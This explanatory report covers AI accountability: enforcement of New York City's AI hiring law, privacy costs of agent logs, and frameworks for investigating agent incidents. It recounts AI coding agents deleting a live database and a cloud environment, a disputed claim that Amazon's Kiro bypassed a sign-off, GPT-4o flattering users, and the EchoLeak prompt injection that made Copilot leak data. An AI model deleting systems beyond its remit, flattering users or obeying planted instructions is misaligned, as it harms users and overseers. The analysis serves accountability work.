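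Employers have some room to avoid New York City's AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. An employer could decide that its recruiters weigh an agent's score and the interview equally, and conclude that it needs no audit. Candidates would have trouble proving otherwise. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that employers published only 19 audits in the law's first six months, but that number alone cannot show how many employers broke the law.

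The required audit would also reveal little about an agent. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to access a system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors can sometimes use data from other employers, but those employers may have given the same agent different instructions and tools, so their results might not apply.

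In December 2025, the state comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". Auditors called the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring software, and 75% of their calls never reached the responsible department. In one case, the helpline told the caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department had received very few complaints and had not looked into why. Since the helpline failed to pass on most of the auditors' calls, the low number of complaints was not evidence that employers were obeying the law.

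The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including problems with the auditors' independence and the data. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the review could not identify employers that had ignored the law completely.

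The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full, including better handling of complaints and closer review of published audits. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the violations the comptroller had identified.

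Kun (2025) argues in *Can AI be Accountable?* that accountability requires someone who can demand information, discuss it and impose a sanction. Local Law 144 provides for information and fines, but the city mostly waited for candidates to start the process. It could instead ask a random sample of employers each year what software they use and how much weight recruiters give it. Self-reporting causes similar problems elsewhere. A later state audit criticised New York for relying on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use (City & State, 2026).

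### The privacy cost of logging

Better records would make audits easier, but they also expose people's private lives. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design agents to record their activity automatically, which is hard to do with human staff. Chan and colleagues warn that when agents do many of a person's daily tasks, information about the agents is almost the same as information about the person. An email agent's log could show whom its user is dating and which doctor she sees. A government could demand such logs from a few large deployers far more easily than it could monitor everyone directly.

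A log can expose people who never agreed to use the agent. The welfare office's log could contain a claimant's medical letter or a landlord's bank details. It could also record how quickly each caseworker reads a file, which a manager might use to set a faster pace.

Business customers have asked for less logging, and some deployers offer services that store no inputs or outputs. Such services can still block obvious abuse through real-time monitoring, but an auditor would have no record to examine months later. Data protection laws can also limit what deployers keep, while studying slow harms such as biased hiring may require records kept for years.

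Chan and colleagues suggest keeping more detailed records for riskier uses and giving each person only the access they need. A researcher might see totals, an auditor might see cases without names, and an investigator might have to convince an independent adjudicator before seeing a named person's record. These limits are sensible, but they work only if somebody also checks who has opened the logs.

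Even the welfare office, whose agent can stop someone's income, doesn't need to copy everything into its log. To check the office's rule about waiting documents, an auditor needs a case number and the times when each document arrived, a caseworker labelled it, and the agent suspended and resumed the payment. The log can refer to the payslip by number and leave the payslip in the claimant's file, where an auditor would need permission to open it.

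## Finding the causes of an incident

A log may show when an agent deleted a database but not why. To find the cause, investigators need a list of possible explanations and the records to test them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework for such investigations, based on methods from aviation and other fields where accidents are dangerous.

*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a real case that can illustrate the framework. An engineer, Alexey Grigorev, was using Anthropic's Claude Code agent to update a website. A small setup mistake on his new laptop led the agent to misidentify what was live and what it could safely delete. It erased the live site, including a database that held years of course data, instead of some duplicates. Grigorev eventually recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud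 support staff.

### Three kinds of cause

*System factors* are problems in how developers built the agent, so they are present wherever anyone uses it. They can be in the training data, the learning method, the scaffold or the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. In Grigorev's case, training might have made the model too likely to delete things. Even developers can struggle to identify these factors. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI concluded that several changes that each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together.

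*Contextual factors* are conditions of a particular deployment, such as the task, the tools and the information available. A user may give vague instructions, a tool may be more powerful than the task requires, or an attacker may plant text for the agent to read. Grigorev's laptop gave the agent wrong information, and the agent's tools let it delete a live site.

*Cognitive errors* are visible flaws in how the agent carried out the task. Ezell and colleagues divide them into four types, which they illustrate with an agent that adds card payments to a website:

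- **Observation:** It overlooks existing code and plans to write the same thing again.
- **Understanding:** It doesn't realise that a subscription means billing customers repeatedly.
- **Decision-making:** It builds its own form for card details instead of using the payment company's safer one.
- **Action execution:** It leaves out the code that should handle errors.

Here, "cognitive" describes the agent's behaviour and doesn't imply that it thinks as people do. Grigorev's agent made an error of understanding when it mistook the live site for something it could delete. System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which come immediately before the harm. When the categories overlap, Ezell and colleagues advise choosing the one that best points to a remedy.

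### Records that test each explanation

Ezell and colleagues also match each kind of cause to the records that could confirm it or rule it out. The table's hypotheses about the deleted website follow this scheme.

| Kind of cause | Hypothesis | Records that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | A recent update made the model readier to delete things | Change logs, training documentation, the system prompt, logs from each part of the scaffold |
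| Contextual | The laptop gave the agent wrong information about what was live | The user's prompt, the files the agent read, tool settings and error messages |
| Cognitive | The agent mistook the live site for a duplicate | The agent's reasoning text, responses and actions |

An agent's reasoning text and actions can help test for all three kinds of cause. Ezell and colleagues link the user's prompt only to contextual factors. This seems too narrow, because investigators need to see a request to tell whether the agent misread it.

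A model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer, so replaying the task with the laptop's settings corrected is a stronger test. The welfare office could similarly replay a case with a different file search. A replay requires the same model version and scaffold, so the developer usually has to cooperate.

Without internal records, outsiders can often list the possible causes of an incident but can't tell which one was responsible. In 2025, researchers found a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant, called EchoLeak, that let an email with hidden instructions make Copilot reveal confidential data. The model may have mistaken the attacker's instructions for the user's, or it may have recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. These errors need different fixes, and public accounts of EchoLeak don't show which one occurred.

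Records can also be deleted before anyone asks for them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote their paper, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default, so a job applicant who discovered an agent's mistake after two months might find that the evidence was gone.

### Organisational causes

Aviation investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which sorts causes into four levels. *Unsafe acts* are the errors closest to the accident, such as a pilot's slip in a practised skill. *Preconditions* include the pilot's working environment. *Unsafe supervision* includes a manager planning an inappropriate operation. *Organisational influences* include the company's processes.

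Cognitive errors roughly correspond to unsafe acts, and contextual factors to preconditions. But the framework for agents has no clear place for the top two levels. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that human-factors methods trace accidents back to organisational practices, yet their detailed list of causes omits staffing, deadlines, usage targets and missing approval rules. The records they recommend would show that an agent used an engineer's password, but not who decided this was acceptable.

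Grigorev identified such a cause himself when he wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and removed safety checks by letting it make and carry out the changes from start to finish. In a company, an investigator should also ask who approved that way of working.

Organisational causes are hard to test, which is one reason to leave them out. A deadline, for example, may affect every team, including those that have no accidents. Investigators therefore need to use approval rules, staffing records and interviews to show how the deadline influenced the team that had the accident. If they don't collect this evidence, they will tend to blame the agent or its user.

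### The Kiro outage

The 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in December 2025 shows how much it matters which cause investigators choose. Engineers had let Amazon's Kiro agent change a live system, and it deleted and recreated a cloud environment. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on accounts from four people familiar with the matter. They said AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators and gave the tools the same permissions.

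Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected". The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one region in mainland China. Amazon says no customer contacted it about the problem.

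Both sides therefore agree that permissions mattered, but accounts of the missing second approval differ. Wang and colleagues write that Kiro "bypassed" the two-person sign-off required for changes to live systems, which suggests that the agent got around an active control. According to The Decoder, AWS normally requires a second person's approval, but these engineers didn't need one, so there was no control for the agent to get around. Amazon says it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems after the outage, which fits The Decoder's version better.

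The Financial Times also reported that another of Amazon's AI tools had caused a second outage. Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon had therefore denied that the event involved AWS, not that it took place.

### Who is responsible under each explanation

Each explanation of the Kiro outage puts responsibility on somebody different.

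| Explanation | Who would be responsible | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro chose a drastic repair for a bug | The team that develops Kiro | The agent's reasoning text, and repeated runs on a copy of the system |
| The engineer let Kiro work without checking each step | The engineer | Kiro's settings and the record of approvals |
| The engineer's account had too many permissions, and Kiro inherited them | Whoever set up the account | The history of changes to its permissions |
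| Nobody else had to approve the change | Managers who set the approval rules | The rules in force that day |
| Amazon pressed staff to use Kiro | Senior leaders | Usage targets and interviews with the engineers |

Amazon developed Kiro, deployed it and employed the engineer, so most of these explanations attribute the incident to the company. "User error" may do so too, because Amazon did not say in its statement who misconfigured the access controls. If an administrator did, blaming the user would put the engineer in a moral crumple zone.

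Amazon also sells Kiro to other companies, which gives it a reason to defend the product. Critics may have motives too, since Gizmodo reports that Amazon steered employees towards Kiro when some engineers would have preferred rival tools.

Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but that doesn't explain why the deletion happened. To find out, Amazon could give the same bug to Kiro and to engineers many times, each time on a copy of the system. If Kiro often deleted the environment and the engineers almost never did, Amazon was wrong to call the AI's involvement a coincidence. If narrower permissions prevented the outage every time, the broad permissions were also a cause, and Amazon would have two problems to fix.

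The evidence for pressure from management is weaker. Engadget reports that Amazon's leaders wanted 80% of staff to use Kiro every week and tracked adoption closely, but nothing published shows that this target influenced the engineer involved.

Amazon gave a more useful explanation of one of several outages on its shopping site in March 2026. According to Nolan, an internal document had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon replied that only one of the outages involved an AI tool. It said an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems had let the error spread further than they should have. This explanation includes a contextual factor, an error of understanding, a human decision and an organisational weakness,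 although Amazon described the cause as "unrelated to AI".

### The Agent Incident Registry

Investigators also need to know whether a cause recurs elsewhere. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and court records, found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. Every record has a source and a supporting quotation.

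The registry separates actual harm from a demonstration that harm is possible. EchoLeak counts as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer, whereas the Replit deletion counts as harm. The registry also records whether the agent acted, or someone attacked the AI, or a person acted on its output. The case of the engineer who followed advice from the outdated wiki would belong in the last group.

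| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| A failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A vulnerability or threat that someone disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Overall, 38% of the records involve actual harm, but this share depends mainly on how many vulnerability reports and demonstrations the registry includes, so it can't measure how often agents fail.

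The same problem affects comparisons between levels of autonomy. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, harm occurred in 8% of those involving assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems. But vulnerability reports and demonstrations make up 76 of the 83 assistant records and only 26 of the 59 fully autonomous ones. Among failures with no attacker, harm occurred in all four assistant records and 13 of the 16 fully autonomous ones. The registry therefore provides little evidence that greater autonomy causes more harm.

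It is more useful for finding gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. In every case, an attacker hides instructions in the information a tool returns. The Replit deletion involved no attacker, so an agent could pass all these tests and still delete a live database.

General repositories, including the AI Incident Database, cover a wider range of harms but don't consistently require details about how an agent failed. Kumar and colleagues wanted every record to include the agent's role, autonomy and tools, what started the event and whether any safeguard worked. Public sources often lacked this information, and better forms can't make up for evidence that companies keep private. How much access the agent's tools had is unknown for all 487 records, and the sources for 390 don't establish whether safeguards worked.

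The registry also excludes audits of biased outputs and conventional software that ranks people or decides who is eligible for something, so it can't support general conclusions about automated discrimination. A second person checked every record but could see the original labels, so there is no independent measure of agreement. The researchers acknowledge a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents.

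### Reporting duties in the European Union

A legal duty to report could reveal evidence that companies would otherwise keep private. *Article 73* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident.

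A provider must normally report an incident within 15 days of learning about it. The deadline is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This rule could stop a company from replacing a faulty model that no one has tested yet.

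Article 73 still leaves the provider to judge the cause first. A company that regarded its AI's involvement as a coincidence might conclude it had nothing to report. The article would probably not have covered the Kiro outage anyway, because the outage happened in China and coding tools are not generally high-risk systems under the Act.

The duty also has little practical effect so far. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the July 2026 amendment delayed the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, including the human-oversight rules. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so its start date of 2 August 2026 seems to stand. But the delayed sections also contain the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

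Article 55 of the Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The amendment did not postpone this duty. The European Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. An earlier draft of the accompanying code of practice asked for a root cause analysis, but Ezell and colleagues noted that the EU had not explained how to conduct one.

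For now, EU authorities are more likely to hear about an agent's failure from the developer of its model than from the company that deployed it. The developer may have the agent's inputs and outputs, but it probably won't know if the deployer removed an approval rule or cut the staff who checked the agent's work.

### Investigators from outside the company

The people who run public databases can't demand private records. Companies have the records but little incentive to publish findings that embarrass them. Regulators can demand records, but Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the technical expertise to analyse them. A company can also give independent specialists access, as OpenAI did when it provided internal records to the evaluator METR for an investigation published in August 2026.

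Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers prepare for such investigations by setting up secure access to their models, on site or through a restricted connection. Investigators may have to keep customers' data and trade secrets confidential, but they could still publish part of the evidence. In the Kiro case, Amazon could release the approval rules that applied on the day of the outage and a list of the agent's actions with customers' details removed. Outsiders could then check whether Kiro bypassed a sign-off or never needed one.
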